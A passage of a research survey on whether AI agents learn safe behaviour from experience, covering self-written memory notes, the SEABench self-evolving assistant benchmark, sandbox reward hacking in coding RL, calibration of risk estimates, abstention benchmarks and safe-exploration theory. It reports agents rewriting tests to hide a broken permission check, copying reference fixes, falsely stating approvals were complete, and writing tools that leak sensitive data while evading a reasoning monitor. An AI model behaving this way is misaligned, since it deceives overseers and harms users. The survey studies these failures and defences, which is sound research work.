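Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways for this to happen. Let $\text{sc}(H)$ be the situations in which the original experience $H$ justifies the lesson, and $\text{sc}(m)$ the situations that the wording of the note $m$ covers. The agent makes a mistake in writing if the note covers too much:

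$$\text{sc}(m) \setminus \text{sc}(H) \neq \emptyset$$

In the database example, the note "the user doesn't want to confirm resets" loses the condition that "the user waived confirmation for resets of the test copy" keeps. Of 599 notes, 93% were broader than what the user had said. Even a well-worded note can't prevent an agent from making a mistake in reading, which happens when it applies the lesson in a situation outside $\text{sc}(m)$. Agents that received the raw transcript instead of a note also skipped checks in 10 to 60% of runs, so careful wording would solve only part of the problem.

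Because of the user's remark, this is partly a case of following instructions too broadly. Another of their experiments is closer to learning by trial. The agent had to make a failing test pass in a project where the code was correct but the test was out of date. It had no instruction to change the test, but the system rejected every edit to the code, so it updated the test, which was the right repair. After ten such sessions, it faced cases in which the test was correct and the locked code had a broken safeguard, such as a permission check that gave administrator rights to unknown users. The right response was to leave the test failing and report the problem.

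In 82% of runs with its own notes, Claude Sonnet 5 altered the test so that it no longer caught the fault, compared with 3% of runs without memory and 1% with the raw transcripts. The harm in this test came almost entirely from condensing the experience into a rule. On a separate benchmark whose tests can be passed only by cheating, notes from the same sessions raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%. The rate for Claude Fable 5, the strongest model tested, rose only from 18% to 19%, so the weakness may not be permanent.

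### SEABench

Notes are only one thing an agent can change about itself. Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *SEABENCH*, built a benchmark around a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, health records and finances. The agent could change one of three things, depending on the test:

- its controller files, which contain standing instructions and are always in the prompt
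- its memory, including the rules for what to keep and retrieve
- its tools and skills, which are reusable procedures and programs

In each of the 48 task sequences, the agent first did several ordinary tasks. It could try each one up to three times, was told whether it had succeeded, and could update itself. The researchers then switched off updates and tested its safety on new tasks. They scored safety separately and never showed the agent those scores.

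Across all the safety tasks, the self-evolving agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts, or 32%. Agents that could not update themselves failed 833 of the same number of attempts, or 24%, so experience added to an already high failure rate.

Das and colleagues attributed a failure to self-evolution only when a paired agent without updates handled the same task safely and a judge model linked the failure to something the evolving agent had written earlier. By this standard, 316 of 720 final test runs failed because of self-evolution. The paired agents had no failures in those runs, but this is a result of the method, in which a program rewrote each task up to five times to find a version on which the evolving agent failed and its partner did not.

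The larger comparison is fairer because it includes the discarded versions. It is still biased towards the same result, because the search started from tasks that the agent without updates had passed. Neither figure estimates how often such agents fail in ordinary use. The failures can be attributed only to the updates as a whole, since isolating the effect of one update would require a second agent that differs only in that update.

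A useful shortcut can become a hazard. An agent running Kimi K2.5 updated its controller files to say that when a task needed approval, it should "assume standard delegation thresholds". When the user later asked it to tell a vendor coordinator that a record was still pending, the agent drafted a packet stating that the internal approvals were complete. An agent with the same habit could treat a reset that needs the data owner's consent as already approved.

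Changes to tools and skills were the most dangerous, with failures attributed to them in 56% of runs, compared with 39% for controller files and 37% for memory. One agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only if the caller asked it to. Faults in tools are also harder to catch, because the agent's reasoning can look harmless when the fault is inside the program. A monitor that examined this reasoning stopped about 90% of harmful outputs caused by changes to controller files or memory, but only 55% of those caused by tools.

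### Loopholes in the sandbox

In SEABench, the agents drew overly broad lessons from tasks that were sound. A sandbox can also reward the wrong behaviour directly. If the sandbox for the migrating agent checks only that the final tables have the right structure, a reset always passes, so training will favour it.

Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO-RL*, measured how often this sort of thing happens when they train models to fix software bugs. The agent works in a sandbox and earns a reward of 1 if the project's tests pass at the end. Before they added defences, they found these problems:

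| Problem | How often | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the project's version history, which can reveal the fix | 4.6–20.5% | Hide the history while the agent works |
| The agent edits the test files | 2.4–19.4% | Withhold the tests until grading and undo any edits |
| The agent downloads the reference fix | 1.9% | Restrict the network from outside the agent's reach |
| The grader itself applies the reference fix | 2.5% | Remove the affected tasks |

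The training method explains why a rare shortcut can spread. The agent makes several attempts at each task, and attempt $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets the score

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\text{std}(r) + \delta}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward for the group and $\delta$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely. Suppose that seven of eight attempts at a hard bug are honest and fail, while one copies the fix from the version history and passes. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the copied fix scores about $+2.6$ and each honest attempt about $-0.4$. The pull towards cheating is strongest on hard tasks, where honest attempts seldom succeed. By contrast, a grader that lets every attempt pass gives them all a score of 0 and teaches nothing.

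Du and colleagues closed these loopholes before their main training runs, so their figures measure how common shortcuts are but not how their use grows during training. Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, left loopholes open in a comparison run. Cheating was rare for the first 50 rounds, then rose to about two thirds of attempts in the last ten rounds. Their small model had seen examples of cheating before this training, which probably made the loopholes easier to find.

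Their remedy is to repair the sandbox while training continues:

1. The agent's attempts earn their usual rewards, even if they cheat.
2. A detector looks for signs of cheating in what the successful attempts did, such as changes to protected files.
3. A second model proposes a repair to the sandbox.
4. The repair takes effect only if the task is unchanged, the shortcut now fails and a legitimate solution still passes.
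5. The same repair goes to similar sandboxes, and later attempts use the repaired versions.

Lu and colleagues compared this with other responses. The last column gives the share of new problems that the trained agent honestly solved at least once in eight attempts:

| Response to loopholes | Cheating during training | New problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 21.7% |
| Give cheating attempts no reward | 0.14% | 38.3% |
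| Leave cheating attempts out of training | 0.23% | 40.0% |
| Repair sandboxes once, before training | 0.05% | 41.7% |
| Repair sandboxes during training | 0.06% | 46.7% |

Practice in flawed sandboxes left the agent slightly worse at the real job than the untrained agent, which solved 24.2%. Withholding the reward from flagged solutions stopped the cheating almost as well as repairing the sandboxes did, but the detector also flagged many honest solutions, which lost their reward too. With repair, a false alarm does not harm the agent, because no valid repair can block an honest solution.

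Sandbox loopholes have to be repaired early. When the researchers began repairs halfway through, the agent was already cheating. It stopped within two rounds in the repaired sandboxes, but it still cheated in 86% of attempts at new problems where the loopholes were open. It had learned that the shortcut was no longer rewarded in the sandboxes where it practised. If the migrating agent's sandbox starts counting customer records only after months of training, that may be too late to change what the agent does on a system where nobody counts them.

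These experiments used a 4-billion-parameter model on short Python tasks. Repair also depends on a detector for the shortcut, so somebody has to know roughly what cheating looks like.

### Experience without a danger signal

Most of the agents in these studies received no danger signal. In Zhao's main tests, agents stored lessons from harmless tasks. The SEABench agents were told only whether they had finished the job, and the coding agents only whether the tests passed. The results are good evidence that learning from success alone can erode safety, but they provide little evidence about agents that also find out which actions were dangerous. In Gallego's direct comparison, reflection on reward alone sometimes made agents less safe, while one-bit warnings usually led them to behave safely.

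An agent's success at a task does not show that it acted safely. A survey of the field, *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), puts this as "Capability Evidence Is Not Safety Evidence", and *DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. The researchers ran every candidate program in six small grid puzzles, including one where the agent must reach a goal without disturbing some sushi on a conveyor belt. Four programs reached the goal in 5 steps with a reward of 50, but two of them knocked the sushi off course. A rule that uses only the reward and the number of steps cannot tell the four apart, however carefully someone tunes it.

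Duan and colleagues propose checking each lesson before the agent stores it. Their system looks for an alternative that earns the same reward through visibly different behaviour, runs both from the same starting point, and asks a language model which is less safe. In the puzzles, the check reduced the share of agents that became less safe at any point during ten rounds of self-updating from 30.4% to 0.4%. The benefit was much smaller for written lessons in customer service, where rule violations fell from 40 to 34 in 176 conversations. The comparison relies on the judging model's general knowledge, so it will probably miss hazards that depend on facts only the company knows, such as which folder holds its backups.

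Experience that does include information about risks can also reduce over-caution. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) describes a household agent whose memory is organised around risks and how to deal with them. At first its lessons made it worse, because it removed each risk as soon as it appeared, for example by turning off a tap before the cup was full. With more practice it learned to wait for a suitable point in the task, and became safe and efficient. However, its memory started with one example run for each risk, so it didn't have to discover the risks itself.

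## Does trial give an agent a better estimate of danger?

How careful an agent should be depends partly on how likely harm is. If one reset in five hits a live database, the agent should stop and ask every time, but if one in ten million does, the delay from asking may outweigh the harm it prevents. Manuals rarely give such figures. Prisma's page includes a warning that a reset loses all data, but it can't show how often a particular company's settings files point to the wrong database. Trial seems better suited to estimating these odds, because an agent can make many runs and count how many went wrong. It is less clear whether agents learn the odds this way, and for the worst hazards the count will usually be zero.

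### Scoring a probability

An agent has good calibration if its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. Of all the actions to which it gives a 20% chance of harm, about 20% should turn out harmful. A common measure, the expected calibration error, sorts predictions into groups with similar probabilities and averages the mismatch:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\bar{y}_b - \bar{p}_b\big|$$

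Here $N$ is the number of predictions, $n_b$ is the number in group $b$, $\bar{p}_b$ is their average stated probability, and $\bar{y}_b$ is the share in which the event happened.

Calibration alone says little about which action to stop. For that, the agent needs discrimination, which researchers usually measure as the chance that a randomly chosen harmful action received a higher probability than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The Brier score reflects both qualities:

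$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the stated probability and $y_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and an agent that always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose an agent considers ten resets, two of which would destroy live data:

| Stated chance of harm | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% for every reset | 0 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
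| 50% for four resets, including the two harmful ones, and 0% for the rest | 0 | 0.875 | 0.10 |
| 5% for every reset | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.18 |

The agents in the first two rows are both perfectly calibrated, but the first knows only the average. The second can distinguish four of the connections from the rest, so a company could review those four and prevent both losses.

Calibration and discrimination don't always improve together. Rabanser and colleagues asked 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, how confident they were after each task. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated. Discrimination also improved on τ-bench's customer-service tasks, but not on GAIA, which tests general assistance with web browsing and files. Some of the newest models had worse discrimination on GAIA than older ones.

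### Confidence in success is not confidence in safety

Those models rated their chance of having completed the task, which is what most research on agents' confidence measures. An agent can estimate that chance accurately and still cause harm. For example, an agent about to reset a live database may be 99% sure that it will finish the migration. It may be right, since the tables will have the correct structure, but the reset will also delete the records.

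*NEXUS* (2026) describes a system that estimates harm with a simple statistical model. The model scores an agent's plan on nine features, such as its length and whether it contains steps that delete something or cannot be undone. Adjusting the scores to fit observed rates of unsafe plans cut the calibration error by a factor of about 6.5.

However, the score comes from a separate program, so it is not evidence that an agent has a good sense of danger. The 428 plans were also synthetic. Features of this kind may miss what matters most. Plans to reset a test copy and to reset the live database both contain one step that irreversibly deletes data, so they could easily get the same score.

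### Agents that expect to succeed

Evidence about success still shows how well agents judge their own work without help. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three coding agents 100 difficult tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which requires changes across several files of a software project. A second agent, running on the same model, then estimated the chance that the first would succeed. It could read the project's files but could not run the tests. Some estimates came before the work began, and others came from a review of the finished change:

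| Model | Actual success | Predicted before | Predicted after | Discrimination before | Discrimination after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models were badly overconfident. Estimates made before the work tended to discriminate better than reviews afterwards, even though the reviewer had more information. This held for all three models, but with only 100 tasks, the difference was not statistically significant for any of them. Even the best score, 0.64, was not far above guessing.

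Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible solution distracts the reviewer from what made the task hard. In one case, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The estimated chance of success before the work was 45%, because the agent couldn't check the exact name of a key it needed. The reviewer saw a tidy change whose logic looked sound and estimated 82%, but the change failed. A reviewer of the migration could make the same mistake, since the tables look right after a reset and the missing rows show up only if someone looks for them.

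Estimates made during the work were no more useful. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way into a run to 17% three quarters of the way in, but it fell slightly more in runs that succeeded than in runs that failed.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered the estimates by 13 to 15 percentage points. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by about the same amount for good and bad solutions. The other two models lowered theirs more for bad solutions, which suggests that they had found some real faults, though again the differences were not significant.

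These agents did the work but never found out whether their solutions had passed, so the study doesn't show what an agent could learn from a record of its own failures.

### Confidence trained on outcomes

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, used such a record for training. At every step, his agent writes an action and a number from 0 to 100 for the chance that the whole run will succeed. It attempts each task six times. When an attempt ends, its result $Y$, 1 for success and 0 for failure, becomes the correct answer for every step of that attempt. The reward for stating confidence $c$ is

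$$r = 1 - (c - Y)^2$$

which is 1 minus the squared error in the Brier score. If the true chance of success is $p$, the average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = 1 - p(1-p) - (c-p)^2$$

The average reward for the stated confidence is highest when $c = p$, so the agent does best by stating the true probability. If the true chance is 20%, stating 20% earns 0.84 on average, while stating 90% earns 0.35. The agent also earns reward for completing the task and for writing its confidence in the right format.

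The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on household chores in the text simulator ALFWorld. Hathidara tried four versions of the reward, all of which also encouraged some spread in the stated numbers:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.42 | 0.05–0.12 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.044–0.054 |
| Average confidence | 48% | 8–16% |
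| Discrimination in the first three steps | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Success among the most confident tenth of those early steps | 49% | 56–66% |

Hathidara acknowledges that much of the improvement in calibration consists of learning the average success rate. Only about 5% of steps belonged to successful attempts, since failed attempts run longer. An agent that stated this average at every step would have a calibration error near zero and a Brier score of about 0.044 to 0.054, the same range as the trained agents. The gain in discrimination is modest, but it is better evidence of foresight, and it did not appear in a control agent that had practised only the format.

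The improvement came from the trained agent getting better at recognising, from its first step, which tasks it would fail. It didn't detectably improve at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. For the migrating agent, that would be like learning that migrations of old systems often go wrong, without noticing that the current one is starting to go wrong.

Hathidara repeated the training in two other environments. In TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, the agent got better at telling good attempts from bad ones during the first three steps, but this advantage disappeared over the whole run. He could not separate the effect of confidence training from that of writing the confidence number more reliably. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent succeeded in fewer than 2% of live runs, too few to draw a conclusion.

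Training on recorded runs raised discrimination in all three environments, from a range of 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. However, a formula that used only the step number and the length of the output did better than the trained agent in two of them. Because the agent trained afresh in each environment, the results show that the method can work in more than one environment, but not that confidence learned in one remains accurate in another.

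A developer could apply the method to danger by letting $Y$ record harm instead of success. This might work for common mishaps, but if harm occurs in one run in 10,000, an agent that always says "no danger" scores on average only 0.0001 points per run below one with perfect foresight. Training relies on differences between attempts at the same task, and only about one in 1,700 groups of six attempts would include a harmful one.

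### How many clean runs are enough?

If harm has probability $p$ in each run and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. For a hazard that strikes once in 10,000 runs:

| Sandbox runs | Chance of never seeing the harm |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 37% |
| 30,000 | 5% |

So an agent that practises 1,000 times will most likely learn nothing about this hazard except that it doesn't seem to exist.

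The same formula gives the most that a clean record can establish. With 95% confidence, the highest rate still compatible with $n$ clean runs is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 runs without harm, the true rate of harm could still be 3 in 1,000. At that rate, a company that ran 1,000 migrations a day would lose about three databases a day. The company needs about 3,000 harmless runs to establish the limit $\kappa = 0.001$ from the earlier example, and about 30,000 to establish a limit of 1 in 10,000. If one run causes harm, it needs about 47,000 runs in total to establish the 1 in 10,000 limit.

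Doing 30,000 runs may be feasible. The longest runs in Kaddour's experiment took roughly 15 minutes, and at that speed 100 sandboxes working at once would finish in about three days. Stricter targets make counting failures impractical. Rabanser and colleagues cite an aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which would take three billion hours without such an error to confirm. They also note that nuclear regulators model thousands of possible failures, which doesn't require waiting for each one to happen.

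The arithmetic also holds only if the runs resemble real use and somebody notices every harm. Thirty thousand migrations of the same test database mostly repeat one situation. If the danger comes from a rare settings file that the sandbox doesn't contain, more runs won't reveal it.

Researchers have looked for ways to estimate rare behaviour with fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling, which draws outputs from a second model that misbehaves more often and then corrects for the difference. In its standard form, the estimate is

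$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[x_i \text{ is harmful}]\;\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}$$

where $P(x_i)$ is the probability that the original model produces output $x_i$ and $Q(x_i)$ is the probability that the second model does. Suppose the second model resets the live database in one run out of ten, and each of those runs is 1,000 times less likely from the original. The estimate is then 1 in 10,000, and a few hundred runs are enough to find it.

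It is hard to build a second model that misbehaves in the same ways as the first. The work also concerns single answers to a query. A long agent run involves many choices, each with its own ratio, so the estimates would probably be much noisier.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce the unwanted behaviour and extrapolates to a larger number of queries. The experiments covered deployments up to 1,000 times the size of the test, but only under the assumption that real queries would be of the same kind as the test queries.

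Documentation can be a much easier way than trial to learn how often a rare hazard occurs. If the toolmaker has records from millions of uses, an agent can read the rate in one line, and a developer can combine that figure with counts from the sandbox.

### Reading the odds and living through them

People treat the same odds differently depending on how they learned them. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students choices between gambles for small amounts of money. Half of them read the outcomes and probabilities. The others saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked, seeing one random outcome per press, before choosing which to play for real. Three of the six choices were:

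| First option | Second option | Chose the second after reading | Chose the second after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lose 3 for certain | 10% chance of losing 32 | 36% | 72% |
| Win 3 for certain | 80% chance of winning 4 | 36% | 88% |
| 25% chance of winning 3 | 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 64% | 12% |

Across all six, the groups differed by 36 percentage points on average. Readers chose as if rare outcomes were more likely than they were, and samplers as if they were less likely, a difference called the description-experience gap. In the first row, which is the closest to a hazard, most readers paid to avoid the rare loss, while most samplers risked it.

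Small samples explain much of the gap. The students typically stopped after 15 presses, split between the two buttons. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10% outcome, about 392 will see that outcome once or never, 285 exactly twice and 323 more than twice, so more people will underestimate its probability than overestimate it. In the experiment, 78% of samplers saw the rare event less often than expected. Among those who saw a bad rare event less often than expected, 92% chose the option that contained it, compared with 50% of those who saw it at least as often as expected.

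Hertwig and colleagues suggest that this is one reason doctors and parents disagree about vaccines. A parent reads that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after the DTaP vaccine. A doctor knows the same figure but has probably never seen a case, and would have to vaccinate about 9,700 children to have an even chance of seeing one.

Critics have argued that the gap is only sampling error, and that people respond sensibly to unrepresentative samples. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people underweight rare events more than sampling error explains. More sandbox runs would reduce an agent's sampling error, but would not correct any tendency to discount a danger it had already encountered.

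*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) tested 20 language models on similar choices. In one version, the prompt stated the odds, such as a 70% chance of $100. In the other, it listed 20 or 100 past outcomes of each option. The study compared the models' choices with those of 360 people and of an ideal player who always picks the option with the higher average payoff.

The leading models trained for mathematical reasoning, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, chose much like the ideal player when they read the odds, and only somewhat less so when they saw past outcomes. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 were further from the ideal when they read the odds, and moved much further away when they saw past outcomes. Among smaller open models, even most reasoning models showed a large gap. Many models chose better with 100 past outcomes than with 20.

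This is evidence that current models use stated odds better than raw histories, but it doesn't test training by trial. The models read a log, which is closer to documentation. They took none of the actions in it, and their weights didn't change. The result applies most directly to agents that keep records of past runs in an external memory, where a line such as "3 of 200 resets hit a live database" may be more useful than 200 separate entries. The standard of comparison is also limited, because a player who maximises the average payoff will accept a rare disaster if the usual gain is large enough.

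*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (Horowitz and Plonsky, 2025) came closer to real trial by having two small models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, make 100 choices with feedback after each. In one task, the safe option always gave 0 points. The risky option gained 1 point 90% of the time and lost 10 points otherwise, so it lost points on average. The models chose the risky option in 74 to 90% of rounds, depending on the model and how it received its history, while people chose it in 71%. After a loss, the models mostly avoided the risky option for one round and then returned to it. Newer models may do better, but this pattern is worrying when a shortcut usually saves time and occasionally destroys data.

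### Knowing when not to act

A good estimate makes an agent safer only if it affects what the agent does. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked 12 models questions that nobody can answer reliably, such as whether a price will be higher in ten trading days. The models could give a forecast, search for more information or decline. They gave a forecast 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question and 54% when they also saw a professional-looking panel of market indicators, although their stated probabilities barely changed. In a related test, a panel of invented numbers had about the same effect as a real one.

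Aggarwal measured forecasts about the world, not task success or harm. The effect varied greatly among models, and four of them never gave a forecast, whichever panel they saw. He also found a simple remedy, which was to make models first classify a question as answerable or unanswerable. They classified it as unanswerable 90% of the time and gave a forecast in only 0.4% of those cases. Requiring an agent to state whether it can identify the database it is connected to, before it can run a reset, might help in the same way.

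*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested restraint in agents directly. Its benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 sandboxes. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail of the request, the environment or the tools, so that the agent should act in one and refuse or ask for clarification in the other. An agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores 0. Random choice can score at most 25%.

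The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. On average, models acted correctly in 80.6% of the cases where they should act but held back in only 59.1% of the cases where they should not. Only Claude Opus 4.7 did better at holding back than at acting. In Shang and colleagues' recorded runs, all 20 models similarly acted unsafely more often when there was no safe way to comply than when there was one.

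In AgentAbstain, agents did worst on cases with conflicting evidence, passing 28% of pairs. In one example, a file's label gives its year as 2024, but a registry lists it as 2025. The migrating agent would face the same problem if a connection had "test" in its name but its address belonged to the live server.

The models were no more likely to abstain when an action would change something. They abstained correctly in 58.5% of tasks that involved changes and 61.8% of tasks that were only requests for information. Seven models cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. In tasks where the warning sign appeared only during the run, 74% of the failures involved an agent that had seen the sign in a tool's output and still went ahead.

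AgentAbstain doesn't measure agents' probability estimates, so it can't show whether these agents underestimated the danger or ignored it. Forcing agents to consider consequences has had mixed results. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026), giving agents a prediction of an action's results before they took it lowered the rate of safe behaviour by 3.4 percentage points for Qwen3.5-27B and raised it by 2.6 for GPT-5.6-Terra. Tying Terra's decisions more closely to the prediction raised its safety by 5.8 points but lowered task completion by 4.7.

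Another option is to take the decision away from the model and base it on both the chance of an error and the severity of its consequences. *CASEL* (2026) presents a system that does this before each action. Its first step, recalibrating the estimated chance of failure, cut the calibration error by 94.5% but the Brier score by only 9.3%, so the probabilities became accurate on average but not much more useful for distinguishing failures from successes. Taking consequences into account helped more, reducing the rate of harm to 7.0%, from 14.8% for a system that considered only uncertainty, while task success fell by 1.8 points. A simpler rule, which multiplied the chance of failure by the severity of its consequences, reduced harm further, to 5.8%, but sent 12.6% of actions to a person for approval, versus 8.7% for CASEL.

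## Why is exploration dangerous, and what does a sandbox change?

An agent can count accidents only if it can continue after each one. On a live system, it may fall into a trap, a state it cannot recover from, such as having emptied a database that has no backup. Traps make learning by trial much harder to justify, and theorists have studied what extra help would make it safe.

### Two unlabelled buttons

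Suppose an agent has to recover some lost customer records and faces two unlabelled buttons. One restores the records and the other erases the last copy. Either button is equally likely to be the trap. If the agent presses the left button with probability $q$ and otherwise the right one, the chance that it erases the records is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,q + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-q) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The $q$ cancels out, so no way of choosing does better than an even chance. Only pressing a button would reveal which is which, and by then the damage may be done. The agent can avoid the risk by pressing neither, but then the records stay lost.

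Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. They note that researchers have gotten around it by assuming that the agent can recover from its errors, has prior knowledge of the danger, or can ask someone for help. A sandbox makes errors recoverable, and documentation supplies prior knowledge.

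One true sentence in the manual, such as "the left button erases the records", cuts the risk from one half to zero. If such sentences are right only 90% of the time, the risk is 10%, so the agent's safety depends on the manual's reliability. This reduction in risk is the best theoretical argument for documentation, because an agent can't achieve it through skill at learning alone.

Real agents rarely have to choose without any clues, since the name of a command like `reset` suggests what it does. The argument matters most for local facts that an agent can't guess, such as which of two servers is live or the airline's arbitrary rules in τ-bench.

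### Destroyed or incapacitated

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved a related result about agents that explore for a very long time. It concerns agents that are "asymptotically optimal", which means that in every environment $\nu$ that a computer program could simulate,

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \big(V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})\big) = 0 \quad \text{with probability 1}$$

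Here $h_{<t}$ is everything that happened before step $t$, $V^\pi_\nu$ is the average reward the agent can expect from then on, with later rewards counting less, and $V^*_\nu$ is the highest value any policy could achieve from the same position. An agent in a trap can still meet this standard, because no policy could do better from there.

According to the theorem, for any event, such an agent will eventually either cause it or lose the ability to. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or "incapacitated". Cohen and colleagues chose that word because a capable agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its power to become unable to destroy itself.

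The proof has two steps:

1. The agent has to try everything, again and again. Suppose it has tried some course of action ten times and found it useless. In one possible environment, everything so far would have looked the same, but the eleventh try brings the highest reward forever. An agent that must do well in every possible environment can't rule this out, so it tries again. The same reasoning then applies to the twelfth try.
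2. Trying everything is eventually fatal. If a course of action has at least some fixed chance of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving shrinks towards zero as the tries add up.

The theorem also assumes that the real environment offers no way to earn nearly the highest reward forever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring.

This result concerns the very long run and doesn't predict when the destruction will happen. It also applies only to agents that explore enough to be asymptotically optimal, a very demanding standard that nobody asks of today's language-model agents. An agent that weighs what it could lose by exploring against what it is likely to gain can stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example with two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 on every use from then on, or it gives 0 forever.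 At the start, the agent believes there is a 50% chance that the second action will never give a reward and a 25% chance that it already does. Trying it once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. But after a failed try at step 100, one more try is worth at most about 0.46, so the agent takes the safe action from then on. It isn't asymptotically optimal, because it may miss the higher reward.

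The event in the theorem could also be the loss of a live database. The company wants the agent to lose the ability to cause it, and credentials that can't delete live data remove that ability from the start.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Someone who knows the dangers can explore for the agent. Cohen, Catt and Hutter tested this on 10 by 10 grids where each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap that subtracted 30 points on every later step. A mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. The agent handed over control about 7% of the time, when it expected to learn a lot from the mentor's moves. Over 20 runs, its average score was higher than those of its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. But the agent could still make a fatal mistake when acting on its own.

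Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent with a stronger guarantee. It considers many world-models, which are possible accounts of how its environment works, and updates the probability of each as it observes more. At every step it does the following:

1. It takes the most probable world-models until their combined probability exceeds a level $\beta$, such as 95%.
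2. For each policy it could follow, it finds the worst result that any of these models predicts, and it prefers the policy whose worst result is best.
3. If the mentor might do much better than that, or if the worst result is zero whatever the agent does, it lets the mentor choose the action.

In symbols, with $\mathcal{M}^\beta_t$ for the set of world-models from the first step, the policy is

$$\pi^\beta_t = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta_t} V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})$$

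Cohen and Hutter proved that this agent eventually earns at least as much as its mentor and almost never needs to ask. The safety guarantee concerns any event $E$ that has never happened before and that a program could detect within certain limits on time and memory. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

where $\mu_E$ is a world-model that matches reality until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever, and $w(\mu_E)$ is the probability that the agent gives this model at the start. Until $E$ happens, $\mu_E$ predicts exactly what the true model predicts, so no observation can count against it alone. An agent with a high enough $\beta$ therefore keeps it under consideration and treats causing $E$ as worthless.

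This could protect against hazards that nobody has written down. If the company's manual doesn't mention old backups, but the database administrator acting as mentor never deletes them, a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably leave them alone too. Cohen and Hutter add that a mentor who only watches and intervenes protects less well, because a person might never cause a complicated disaster themselves yet fail to recognise that the agent is about to cause one. The same weakness affects any system where a person approves an agent's actions.

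The guarantee has serious drawbacks. The agent's policy can be computed only when the set of world-models is very simple. The required pessimism can also be extreme. If the agent initially gives $\mu_E$ a probability of one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires a $\beta$ of 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest having the mentor take every action at first, which should raise the probability of the true model and, with it, that of $\mu_E$. There is also no bound on how long the agent takes to match its mentor.

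Another drawback is that the theorem covers good events as well as bad ones. If the administrator has never moved the records to a newer version of the database, a very pessimistic agent probably won't be the first to do so, even if the move would help.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, looked for a rule that doesn't require reasoning about every possible world. Their agent tries to maximise its chance of never causing a catastrophe:

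$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

where $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step $t$, given the situation $x_t$ and the action $y_t$. A product is much less forgiving than an average. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps.

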